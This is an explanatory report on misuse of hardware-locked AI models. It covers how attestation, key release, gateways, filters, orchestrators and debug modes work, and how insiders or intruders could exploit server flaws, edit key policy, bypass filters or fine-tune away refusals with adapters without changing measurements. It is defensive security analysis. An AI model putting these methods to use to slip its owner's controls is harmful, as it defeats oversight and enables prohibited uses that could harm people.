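# Misuse of hardware-locked AI models through hijacked inference and fine-tuning systems

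## What does locking a model to hardware control, and what does it leave open?

An AI model is hardware-locked when its owner stores it in encrypted form and lets only approved machines, running approved software, obtain the decryption key. This lets the owner run a valuable model in a place they do not fully trust, such as a cloud provider's or a customer's data centre, without anyone there taking a usable copy. The lock controls where the model runs, but it has much less control over what people ask the model to do once it is running. An outsider who breaks into the surrounding systems, or an employee who already works on them, may still be able to use the model for prohibited purposes. Misuse in place is the prohibited use or alteration of a model on the hardware authorised to run it, without copying its weights out.

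Some of the most capable models have begun to run outside their owners' data centres. In December 2026 the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models on their own premises. According to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026), neither company can access the customers' workloads. The customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS provides and manages the machines, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Infobae also relays a report that AWS's isolation hardware was one reason Anthropic agreed to the move. Business Quarter reported in *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's models are coming to the service too.

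### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and accelerators

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, estimates that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights for protection because they condense everything expensive about a model: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using stolen weights is cheap by comparison. A thief needs the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND then priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

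Inference is the use of a trained model. Software turns a prompt into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in a long series of matrix multiplications, and turns the result into an answer. This doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes how the model behaves, either by altering the weights or by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters used alongside the weights.

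Accelerators, the chips that do a model's multiplication, are usually graphics processors (GPUs) and are separate from a server's main processor. Weights and prompts have to travel between the two, so a lock that covers only one of them leaves the data exposed in transit. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Anthropic said it would meanwhile rely on its computing suppliers to guard the building and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, the chip maker NVIDIA now lists three generations of GPU that support the necessary isolation: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

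### From encrypted file to answer

The lock relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) and attestation. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which software and settings it is running. The sequence below combines two designs that match on the essentials, one from Pattern Labs and Anthropic and the other from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

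1. The owner encrypts the weights and architecture. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage, under weaker protection than the TEE itself.
2. The owner, alone or with the other parties, builds the program that will load and run the model, and computes hashes over it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and engineers call these fingerprints measurements. The owner writes the acceptable ones into a key-release policy.
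3. The operator, the party that runs the hardware, starts the program on a machine with isolation switched on. The hardware takes its own measurements as the machine boots.
4. A checking service sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine replies with signed evidence about its processor, its GPU and the program, all bound to that number, so that nobody can replay an old reply.
5. The key-release authority, meaning the service and the people who decide which attested machines receive the key, compares the evidence with the policy. Outdated evidence, unexpected firmware or a disabled security feature means no key. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only the attested program can open it.
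6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads them.
7. The service begins to accept requests. Prompts go in and answers come out.

The signature in the fourth step depends on a secret that the manufacturer puts into the chip. On Blackwell GPUs, this is a signing key that is fused in at manufacture and never exposed to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The article also describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. Steps one to six are not repeated when the next prompt arrives.

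Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of exchange that appeared in September 2026. OPAQUE, the confidential-computing company behind it, ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite of 91 checks is weaker evidence than those runs, because it tests the protocol's logic on synthetic certificates and skips cryptographic verification of the GPU. A builder who passes all 91 has still not tested the machine they plan to use.

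### Where the gap lies

The gap is in the seventh step. Inference needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they are still too slow for models of this size. The approved system therefore has to be able to use the model, and anyone who controls the system's inputs can use the model through it.

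Attestation does not help much against misuse through prompts, because it describes the program, and a prompt is only data that the program reads. If one machine answers questions from a bank's customers and an identical machine looks for ways into the bank's network, their attestations would match the same policy and both would get the key.

In Anthropic's design, a small trusted program called the loader decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. Most of the inference server is outside the loader, in a part that Anthropic labels untrusted, where engineers can change the code often. The design guarantees that weights and user data stay confidential whatever the untrusted part does. But the untrusted part can send requests to the loader, so an intruder there might still be able to use the model without being able to read its weights. The loader accepts only programs that a secure build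 server has signed after review by several engineers, which limits the calculations an intruder could run but not the questions they could ask the model. In the same post, Anthropic suggested that the loader could require a signature from a safety classifier (a separate model that screens requests) before it runs inference. In June 2025, this possible remedy was an idea in what Anthropic called early work.

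NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* draws the boundary much wider, placing the whole inference server inside the measured virtual machine, along with anything else that touches readable weights, prompts or responses. If the owner builds its safety filters into the measured program, an operator who strips them out changes the measurement and gets no key. The drawback is that more code sits inside the boundary, and any part of it may have a flaw. Even with this design, the owner does not choose which requests the model receives. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer controls which inputs enter, where the outputs go and what the logs retain, while the application's developer is responsible for deciding who may send requests.

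The model's owner may not see how the model is being used. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the model provider sees neither inputs nor outputs, which is a selling point for customers who want to keep their data private. The Canadian AI company Cohere likewise promises that its Model Vault product hides customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud provider, as Kerner reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). A company that serves its model from its own machines can look for suspicious requests if its privacy terms allow, but a provider that can't see the data has to leave that work to the customer or to software inside the TEE.

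Other ways of tying a model to hardware have the same problem. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues scrambled a model's parameters using physical quirks of the chip it should run on, such as the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The method needs no key-release service. It is meant to stop an adversary who has the model but not the authorised hardware, and the researchers say they did not design it to stop people with physical access to that hardware.

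### What the published threat models cover

In their threat model, the list of attacks a system should withstand, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). They consider attacks on the integrity of the code inside the TEE and the confidentiality of the data there. A prohibited prompt sent through the proper channel compromises neither. The paper also excludes training and fine-tuning from its scope. These limits suit a paper about secrecy, but the paper doesn't address control over how a model is used, which some readers may expect "secure inference" to include.

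NVIDIA says its design should stop a host administrator from reading the protected memory, a thief from taking readable weights off a disk, and anyone from attaching ordinary debugging tools to the running workload. It says the design does not protect against a malicious program image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs its own prompts, or a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. The design also does not protect against side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) or physical attacks.

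Locking a model to hardware doesn't protect it from vulnerable inference code. Attestation confirms that the approved program loaded, but not that the program is free of flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list errors in the code that reads incoming data as a way for an attacker to run their own instructions inside the TEE. By then the TEE has received the key and the weights are readable, so the attacker could try to send the weights out or use the model where it is. After fixing the flaw, the owner must also remove the old version's measurement from the policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, which will still pass attestation, and exploit the known flaw. Debug mode creates a similar danger because it lets engineers inspect or alter a running system, which weakens the system's isolation.

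The other is the key-release administrator. Anyone allowed to edit the release policy can, in the paper's words, "technically decrypt the model architecture & weights", however strong the hardware is. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted file and grants themselves permission to decrypt it. That example involves theft, but the same power would also allow someone to misuse the model in place, which the paper does not pursue. An administrator could approve the measurement of an altered program, such as one without filters, and every later attestation would be genuine.

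Moving the key service does not make this problem go away. The paper considers three places for it:

- At the cloud provider, which is convenient. But the provider itself, or anyone who takes over the owner's account there, might then reach the key.
- On the owner's own machine, which takes the cloud account out of the picture. The owner then has to build a secure key service and connect it safely over an outside network.
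- Inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. This is the hardest to engineer, and the paper reads RAND's two highest security levels as requiring it.

All of these choices are about who can obtain the key. A machine that has obtained it properly still answers the prompts it receives.

### Misuse in place, theft, account abuse and copying

RAND limited its report to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It named misuse of legitimate interfaces as an important problem but left it for others to study. Misuse in place fits neither category well, because the attacker steals nothing but is not an ordinary user of the interface either. The attacker has taken over some part of the serving stack (the software that passes requests to the model and returns the output), the orchestrator (the software that decides which jobs run on which machines) or the key-release authority.

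| | What the wrongdoer controls | What they gain | What the lock does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | A place where the weights or the key are readable | A copy that runs on any suitable machine | Blocks it while the TEE and key release hold |
| Misuse in place | The systems around the model | Outputs, or an altered model on the same hardware | Confines it to approved machines |
| Account abuse | A customer's login | Outputs that get past the filters | Nothing |
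| Copying by training on outputs | A large supply of answers | A second model that imitates the first | Nothing directly |

The second and third rows differ in whether the attacker controls the systems around the model. Someone with a stolen customer password is still an account abuser, because they face the same filters, usage limits and logs as the customer. If they get behind the filters, or can send requests that no log records, this becomes misuse in place. An insider may have this kind of access from the start. For example, a technician who maintains the gateway at a customer's site could break the rules and use the model without needing an exploit.

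A single intrusion can also belong to two rows. Training a new model on another model's answers takes a great many answers. An ordinary account will usually run into volume limits, but someone who controls the serving stack may not. Clifford and colleagues say that their locks do nothing to prevent this kind of extraction. Encrypting the weights does not prevent it either, because the answers have to leave the TEE in readable form.

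### What the lock does achieve

Locking is still useful because it protects against the theft of a usable copy, which is about the worst outcome for an owner. The thief can run such a copy without restrictions or monitoring, on as many machines as they can afford, and nobody can take it back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. If the model is locked, the thief gets an encrypted file that they can't currently run anywhere, though they may store it in the hope that the key leaks or the encryption fails.

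The owner can also withdraw access. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model provider disables a key, and the correct result is that decryption fails when the machine boots or the service starts. A running machine already has the weights in memory, so in this design disabling the key seems to take effect only at the next restart. An honest operator can act faster by cutting the power or the network. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs the weights. They also advise logging every use of the key in all cases, which would let the owner see each time a machine unlocked the model, but not what the machine did next.

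Hardware locking also limits an intruder to the machines they control, for as long as they control them. This constrains an outsider who has a few machines for a weekend, and it rules out some uses. Running a large model for millions of users, or fine-tuning it repeatedly, takes sustained computing that somebody is likely to notice is missing. The limit matters less when a few good answers are enough to do the damage. It matters least when the wrongdoer is the operator, who may have a whole data centre of approved machines and no reason to restart them.

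All these benefits depend on the secrets stored in the hardware staying secret. Help Net Security notes that, under OPAQUE's standard, a verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether the key is authorised or an attacker has already extracted it from a chip. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips. An attacker who uses an extracted key to forge attestations may be able to obtain the model's decryption key on their own machine, and would then not need to misuse the model in place.

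## Which parts of a serving system decide how a locked model is used?

Many parts of a serving system affect what a locked model does, and most of them can sit outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). A request passes through six of them on its way to the model and back. Three others don't handle requests, but the people who run them decide which software a machine loads, whether the machine gets the decryption key, and who can log in to it.

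### The path of one request

Suppose a bank runs a locked model in its own data centre, and an analyst there asks it to summarise a contract. The analyst's application sends the request with a credential, often an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the caller. The credential determines the caller's permissions and limits. Someone who steals an existing key gets only its owner's permissions, but an administrator of the credential system could issue a new key with generous limits, and requests that carry it would look like any other caller's.

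The request next reaches the gateway, which checks the credential, counts the request against a limit, usually records it and passes it on. A gateway administrator could admit an unapproved caller, lift a limit or send their own prompts. If the analyst's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, the administrator could also read and rewrite the analyst's prompts. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a way to prevent this, in which the customer's software encrypts each request so that only the TEE can open it. The load balancer, which spreads requests across machines, then carries only ciphertext. This protects the analyst's prompts, but it wouldn't stop an administrator from admitting an unapproved caller, who would encrypt prompts in the same way.

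Safety filters screen the prompt before it reaches the model, and often the answer too. An administrator can route requests around a filter that runs outside the TEE. If requests are encrypted all the way to the TEE, such a filter receives only ciphertext and can't screen them, so the filter has to run on the customer's side or inside the TEE. Attestation detects the removal of a filter from the measured program, but it can miss changes to the filter's settings. If the program fetches settings such as a blocking threshold or a list of exempt customers after it starts, someone can loosen them without changing the measurement. Cohere includes the container policy and the machine's start-up configuration among the things a customer must trust, publishes both for audit, and says its system enforces them while it runs.

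The orchestrator then picks a machine. Cohere places the orchestrator outside the trust boundary, where it can schedule jobs and route traffic but can't read prompts or answers. Someone who hijacks it could start an extra copy of the approved program for their own use. The copy would pass attestation because both the program and the machine are approved. The key-release log would show one more release, which may not stand out on a cluster that adds and drops machines as demand changes. Attackers have already hijacked clusters managed by Ray, a widely used orchestrator, for their computing power.

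The inference server groups requests, runs the model on the accelerators and returns the answers. NVIDIA expects servers such as its own Triton and TensorRT-LLM and the open-source vLLM to run inside the measured virtual machine. Whoever controls the server can give the model any prompt, skip checks that run in the same program, alter the answers and perhaps load an adapter. The server is also the only part of the path that handles the weights in readable form.

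The answer travels back through any output filter and the gateway. Someone who controls either one could keep a copy of the answer or send it elsewhere. Restricting outgoing traffic is less effective here than against weight theft. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fill a terabyte, whereas a long written answer fills a few kilobytes and leaves over a connection that the service has to keep open.

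### The parts that change the system

Software build and release comes first because it produces the program that everyone else approves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment a lucrative target because an intruder there can insert code into the program that will later decrypt the weights. The inserted code would be part of the official release, so the key-release policy would include its measurement. Attackers can also compromise the build tools. At Black Hat 2016, Aumasson and Merino showed that developers of software for Intel's SGX isolation technology were downloading build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have tampered with them.

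The main protection is a reproducible build, which produces an identical file every time anyone repeats it. The model's owner, the operator and the customer can each build the program from the published source and compare results. For this to work, the compiled code, the container that holds it and the final machine image must all be reproducible. If they aren't, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished file with its source, or relying on a build that a third party has already checked.

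NVIDIA describes a key-release service with three components: a broker that receives the machine's request and releases the key, an attestation service that checks the evidence, and a store of reference values, which are the measurements accepted as good. Anyone who can edit the reference values therefore has the same power as an administrator of the key-release policy. Someone who controls the build system can also have this power. Cohere's build pipeline both produces the virtual machine's image and registers its measurements, so an intruder there might alter the program and have the result recorded as genuine in one step. As a safeguard, Cohere makes the pipeline reproducible and open to audit, which helps if someone outside the company repeats the build.

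Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two forms of maintenance access. An engineer may be able to log in to a machine and run commands on it, or may have access to the administration interfaces around it, which allow the engineer to shut it down, duplicate it or change its security settings without logging in. If a company removes remote login but leaves those interfaces open, an engineer with access to them can still take these actions.

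The table shows what a person who controls each part could do, assuming that the TEE itself works as intended.

| Part | What its controller could make the model do | Must the weights leave? | Would the attested measurement change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Answer unapproved callers, or approved callers beyond their limits | No | No |
| Gateway | Answer prompts that bypass limits or logs; answer rewritten prompts if the gateway can read them | No | No, if the gateway is outside the measured program |
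| Safety filters | Answer prohibited prompts | No | Yes, if someone removes a filter from the measured program; no, if the filter is outside it or reads its settings later |
| Orchestrator | Run extra copies for one person's use; stop serving everyone else | No | No |
| Inference server | Answer any prompt, without the checks in that program, and possibly with an adapter | No, though an intruder could try to send them out | Yes, if someone replaces the program before launch; no, if someone exploits it while it runs |
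| Output handling | Deliver answers to the wrong person, or answers that a filter should have stopped | No | No, if it is outside the measured program |
| Build and release | Anything the altered program allows | No | Yes, but every release brings a new measurement, and approvers expect it |
| Key-release policy | Run under an altered program | No | Yes, but the altered policy accepts it |
| Maintenance access | Anything the engineer's permissions allow | No | No, for a login to a running machine; debug modes appear elsewhere in the attestation |

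Every entry in the third column is "no", so a monitor that looks only for weights being copied out of the facility would miss all nine. The last column shows that attestation is good at catching someone who swaps the program without also controlling the policy. It offers little protection for the gateway, the credentials or the orchestrator, where a dishonest employee of the operator is most likely to have legitimate access.

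### Why an exploited server can still pass attestation

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running server changes data in memory, such as a pointer to the next instruction or a variable that records whether a caller has permission. The files that the hardware measured at launch stay the same, and so does the measurement.

Repeating the attestation after startup would not fix this by itself. If the key-release authority asked for new evidence every hour, the hijacked machine would send the same correctly signed launch measurements. Some processors also provide registers that software can add to while the machine runs, but these record only the events that trusted software reports. An attacker who takes over the server through a memory error has no reason to report the takeover.

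How much this matters depends on how often inference servers have serious flaws, and the record from 2025 and 2026 is poor.

### Flaws in widely used inference servers

The largest group of disclosed flaws comes from unsafe deserialisation. A large model usually runs as several processes that send each other messages. Deserialisation turns the bytes of a message back into objects the program can use. Python's pickle format can carry instructions as well as data, so a server that unpacks a pickle message from an untrusted sender may run that sender's code.

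In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported this pattern in several inference servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), Oligo traced it to code in Meta's Llama framework that other projects had reused. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* names vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server as projects that fixed the flaw. Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve had not fixed it, and Oligo judged the fixes in SGLang, another open-source server, to be incomplete.

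SGLang appeared repeatedly in the 2026 notices of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC described a group of pickle flaws that the project fixed. Anyone who could reach a particular message channel could exploit one of them without logging in. In May, CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. In July, it published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), about a feature for models that spread their calculations over many GPUs. The May and July flaws affect only servers with certain optional features switched on. In both cases, CERT/CC got no response from the maintainers and knew of no patch when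 it published.

Another group of flaws consists of memory errors, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data and can overwrite its own instructions or records. vLLM had such a flaw in how it handled images and video, which Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates as critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor a user's help. Triton had several, and the security company Wiz found three that an attacker could combine. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that an attacker could manipulate the model's responses as well as steal the model. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one of the three as an out-of-bounds write that a request could trigger.

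| Product | Class of flaw | Fix, or status at disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | Unsafe deserialisation | A safer engine became the default, May 2025 | Oligo Security |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | Unsafe deserialisation | Added a check that messages are authentic, May 2025 | Oligo Security |
| Max Server, CVE-2025-60455 | Unsafe deserialisation | Replaced pickle with a safer format, June 2025 | Oligo Security |
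| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 | Memory error | Version 25.07 | OSV |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Memory error in media handling | Version 0.14.1 | Red Hat for the rating, Tenable's *CVE-2026-22778* for the fix |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059, -3060 and -3989 | Unsafe deserialisation | Version 0.5.10 | CERT/CC |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | Code execution through a malicious model | No response from the maintainers | CERT/CC |
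| SGLang, three flaws, May 2026 | Code execution and path traversal | No patch | CERT/CC |
| SGLang, expert-parallel flaw, July 2026 | Unsafe deserialisation | No patch | CERT/CC |

AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists further Triton flaws from September 2025, including memory errors that NVIDIA fixed in version 25.08, one release after the fix for Wiz's finding.

These notices concern the servers in general and don't report attacks on locked models. A locked installation should be harder to reach, since a stranger on the internet would ordinarily have to get past the gateway first. The malicious-model flaw also matters less if the key-release policy names the exact model file that the server may load. But two features of locked systems help an attacker. A media file inside an encrypted request passes through the gateway unread, so nothing outside the TEE can inspect it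 for signs of an attack. And when a model runs across several machines, NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves securing the connections between them to the application. An unsafe message channel on that network could be open to the operator's own staff, whom the lock is supposed to keep out.

A flaw in the server can also undo the protection against theft. CERT/CC described six more SGLang flaws, most of which require no login. One of the six lets an attacker extract a model's weights. If such a server ran inside a TEE, a strict limit on outgoing connections might stop the intruder from taking the weights but not from using the model.

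### Debug and maintenance modes

Engineers need to see inside a system to find out why it is slow or broken, and a TEE exists to prevent that. Manufacturers therefore provide modes that relax the isolation. NVIDIA gives its H100 GPU three settings:

- Off, in which the GPU works normally and none of the confidential-computing features are active.
- On, in which all of those features are active. The GPU disables its performance counters, because their readings could reveal what a program is doing.
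- DevTools, which lets developers profile and trace their code.

*Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of NVIDIA slides, explains that the DevTools setting turns the protections off while the driver keeps using the same code paths. This helps developers because the program behaves much as it would in production, but the machine would also look protected to anyone who checks only whether the program runs properly. In the full mode, firewalls block NVIDIA's profiling tools, according to NVIDIA's operations guide.

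According to NVIDIA's release notes for the Hopper generation, the driver in full mode accepts no work until the attestation software or a user sets a flag that marks the GPU as ready. In DevTools mode the GPU sets this flag automatically, so a GPU may accept work without having passed attestation. The notes advise users to attest the GPU before giving it work, and NVIDIA says that attestation will identify a GPU in DevTools mode and fail. According to the slides, the mode can't change while the GPU is running. To switch a production machine to DevTools mode, an operator must reset the GPU, which clears the weights from it, and then request the key again.

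Processors have their own debug modes. Under both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate whole virtual machines, someone can launch a virtual machine with debugging allowed, and the host can then read the memory that the TEE would otherwise hide. The signed report records this setting in a separate field from the program's measurement, so a key-release policy that compares only the measurement would accept a debuggable machine running the approved program. The policy also has to check the debug field and refuse any machine with debugging on.

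It also has to check the processor and the GPU together. According to Intel, a GPU's isolation relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data passing between the two. If the processor were in debug mode, an operator could read prompts and weights in its memory before they reached the GPU, even with the GPU in its full mode.

The main reason to refuse debug machines without exception, given by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is that if a program can decrypt the weights in debug mode, somebody can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too. Engineers can still use a debug machine with a different model and a key that doesn't decrypt anything valuable, but they can't study a fault that appears only with the real weights on the real system.

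### Removing standing access

Standing access lets an engineer log in at any time without asking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest removing it by installing no control software inside the virtual machines and restricting the administration interfaces around them. Their example is AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed so that its own staff cannot access it. AWS promises this in its service terms, and the security company NCC Group has reviewed the claim. Customers need outside reviews like this because they can't easily check the promise themselves.

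NVIDIA's reference design uses a stripped-down operating system inside the virtual machine, which leaves an intruder fewer tools. In its acceptance tests, staff try remote login, the console, debugging and a memory dump. Each attempt should leave a record, and NVIDIA expects it either to fail or to go through a "break-glass" procedure (emergency access under special rules), which must not expose the model or its key.

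*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* describes a stricter design, in which a machine starts in a privileged phase so that engineers can set it up. The machine then switches permanently to a secure phase, freezing one of its measurement registers as it does, and rejects every privileged job from then on. An administrator can't reopen it, even for a legitimate repair.

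This slows repair. Engineers have to work from the error messages and statistics that the measured program sends out, and the designers must decide in advance which of these are safe to release. Often the only repair left is a restart. In Hopper's confidential mode, for example, a long-running machine can use up the one-time numbers it needs to encrypt data transfers. The transfers then fail, and NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the whole virtual machine. Each restart repeats the attestation and reloads the weights. At one gigabyte per second, reading a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, and an operator without spare machines is offline for that time.

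The encryption itself is a smaller burden. In NVIDIA's test of a large Qwen model on Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. An operator can make up for that by buying some extra capacity, but that doesn't help engineers debug a machine they can't enter.

### Two-person approval of releases and key policy

The build system and the key-release policy are the two places where one person's change could give an altered program a valid key. If a second person must approve each change, an attacker has to deceive, bribe or hack two people. For releases, Anthropic's 2025 design requires several engineers to review a program before the build server signs it. Two-person approval should also cover the reference values and the list of people who may edit the policy, or an insider could avoid the review by changing those instead.

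If the two people both work for the operator, they are a poor check on it. NVIDIA separates some of these roles. The model's provider defines the approved workload, while a key-release authority manages the reference values. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, that authority is not trusted by default to administer the machines. A reproducible build can extend the separation to the software, since the owner and the operator could each build a release and refuse to approve it if their results differ.

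All this slows down urgent fixes. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* treats any update to the inference server as a change to the measured state, so engineers must take new measurements and approve a policy change before production machines can get the key. A patch for one of the server flaws above would require a rebuild, a comparison, a test, two approvals and a restart of every machine. If the second approver is unavailable overnight, operators must either keep the flawed version in service until the next day or take the model offline.

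While engineers move a cluster to the patched version, some machines still run the old one. If the owner immediately withdraws approval of the old measurement, any old machine that crashes can't return to service, but until approval is withdrawn, an attacker can still start the flawed version and get the key. NVIDIA advises preserving the old values so that engineers can return to a previous version if an update goes wrong. This is sensible for an ordinary update, but after a security fix the owner should keep those values on file without leaving them approved, even though engineers then can't quickly return to the previous version.

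A sensible arrangement would let one person on duty withdraw approval by stopping key release but require two people to restart it, because a mistaken stop is easier to recover from than a mistaken release. However, one malicious or careless employee could then cause an outage. NVIDIA's change controls require staff to record who disabled key release, why, what it affected and how recovery gets approved, so the company can at least find out who was responsible.

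### Short-lived keys and revocation

Revocation, the withdrawal of a machine's permission to use the key, normally takes effect only at the next restart. A short-lived key can make the next check happen sooner, but only if the measured program requests a new key when the old one expires and deletes the weights if it doesn't get one. If the key expires only at the key service, a machine that has already used it is unaffected.

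A lease would work well against an operator who hasn't broken into the program, provided that the program gets the time from a clock the operator can't alter. The operator can't remove the deletion step without changing the measurement. Someone who has exploited the server may be able to stop the deletion, so the owner then needs an honest operator to cut the power.

A shorter lease lets the owner regain control sooner but makes the cluster more vulnerable to key-service failures. With a one-week lease, a machine could keep serving a hostile operator for up to seven days after the owner revoked its permission. A one-hour lease would cut that to an hour at most, but a two-hour key-service failure would then stop every machine in the cluster, including healthy ones. NVIDIA's tests already check that a workload stays shut if the key service is unavailable when it starts, and a lease would extend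 that dependence to the whole time the model is running. An owner could reduce the risk by running a second key service in another place, but that would give an intruder another system to attack.

Changing the encryption key itself is slower, because the owner has to encrypt the weights again, distribute the new file, register it in the policy and retire the old key. The old key will still open any encrypted copy that an attacker has already taken. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies of a model, so that a leaked key exposes fewer of them.

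## Can a locked model be fine-tuned without its weights leaving?

A locked model can be fine-tuned without its weights leaving the approved hardware. If an intruder gets past a system's filters and usage limits, the model may still refuse prohibited requests because its developer trained it to. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. It requires readable weights, which are already available inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so an intruder could train the model there without changing the owner's encrypted file. The difficulty depends mostly on what the approved software allows.

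### Full fine-tuning and adapters

In full fine-tuning, the software gives the model an example, compares its answer with the desired one, and calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the error. Engineers call these results gradients. The software then adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process with more examples. This produces a new set of weights as large as the old one.

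Training takes more memory than inference. With AdamW, a common method of updating weights, the software must store two extra numbers for every weight, as well as the gradients. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, could not train a 14-billion-parameter model this way on their machines, whose GPUs had 96 gigabytes of memory each. A large locked model would need far more memory, and a cluster sized for inference may not have enough.

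Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method. It leaves the original weights as they are and trains two narrow matrices alongside each matrix it adapts. Suppose that one of the model's weight matrices, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. It turns a list of 8,192 numbers, x, into another list, Wx. A rank-16 adapter adds a matrix A, which reduces x to 16 numbers, and a matrix B, which expands those 16 back to 8,192. The output becomes Wx + B(Ax). The sizes are:

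- Original matrix: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 parameters.
- Adapter: (16 × 8,192) + (8,192 × 16) = 262,144 parameters, or 0.39% of the original.

The product of B and A is a full 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, so the model can behave as if training had changed all 67 million weights, although the rank of 16 limits the pattern of those changes. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the method as training a smaller subset of "important" parameters, which is a little misleading because the original parameters stay frozen and the trained ones are new. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that LoRA costs less and needs less training data, while full fine-tuning can produce higher quality.

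Adapters with the same proportions for a whole trillion-parameter model would take up about four gigabytes at one byte per parameter, compared with a terabyte for the model itself. An intruder would bring the adapter file in or create it inside the system, and would have no reason to send it out, so a limit on outgoing traffic would not stop the fine-tuning.

### What a hash of the base weights misses

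When a server loads an adapter next to the base weights, the hash of the base weights stays the same. Google Cloud describes its tuned Gemini models as combining newly learned parameters with the original model when they run. Software can also merge the adapter into the weights permanently, which would change the hash of a saved file. But if the merge happens in memory after loading, the file on disk still matches its original hash.

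The measurement of the program may not help either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program inside the TEE that can load many different models, so that engineers seldom have to change it. The measurement of such a program doesn't identify which model it will load, let alone which adapter. To establish what will answer the next prompt, a check has to cover several things besides the program:

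- the base weights and architecture
- every adapter, and which callers' requests go to it
- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the software places before each user's message
- the safety filters, with their thresholds and lists of exempt customers

The system prompt belongs on the list because anyone who can edit it can change the model's behaviour without training. The check also has to run each time the program loads one of these items, because a check only at startup would miss an adapter that the server loads later.

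Filters matter more once a model has lost its refusals. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, concludes that fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model but can leave those on the surrounding platform in place. A filter that blocks instructions for an attack would still block them after the model had stopped refusing to write them, unless the same intruder also controlled the filter.

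### What an intruder would have to change

In the first and most restrictive kind of deployment, the approved program can only run inference. It contains no training code and accepts no adapters, so an intruder would have to change the program. They could try to get an altered version approved through the build system or the key-release policy, which would leave a new measurement on record. Or they could exploit a flaw in the running server and add their own training code in memory. That leaves the measurement unchanged, but the code has to work with an unfamiliar model, in whatever memory is free, without crashing a service others are using. Changes made only in memory also disappear at the next restart, when the program decrypts the original file again.

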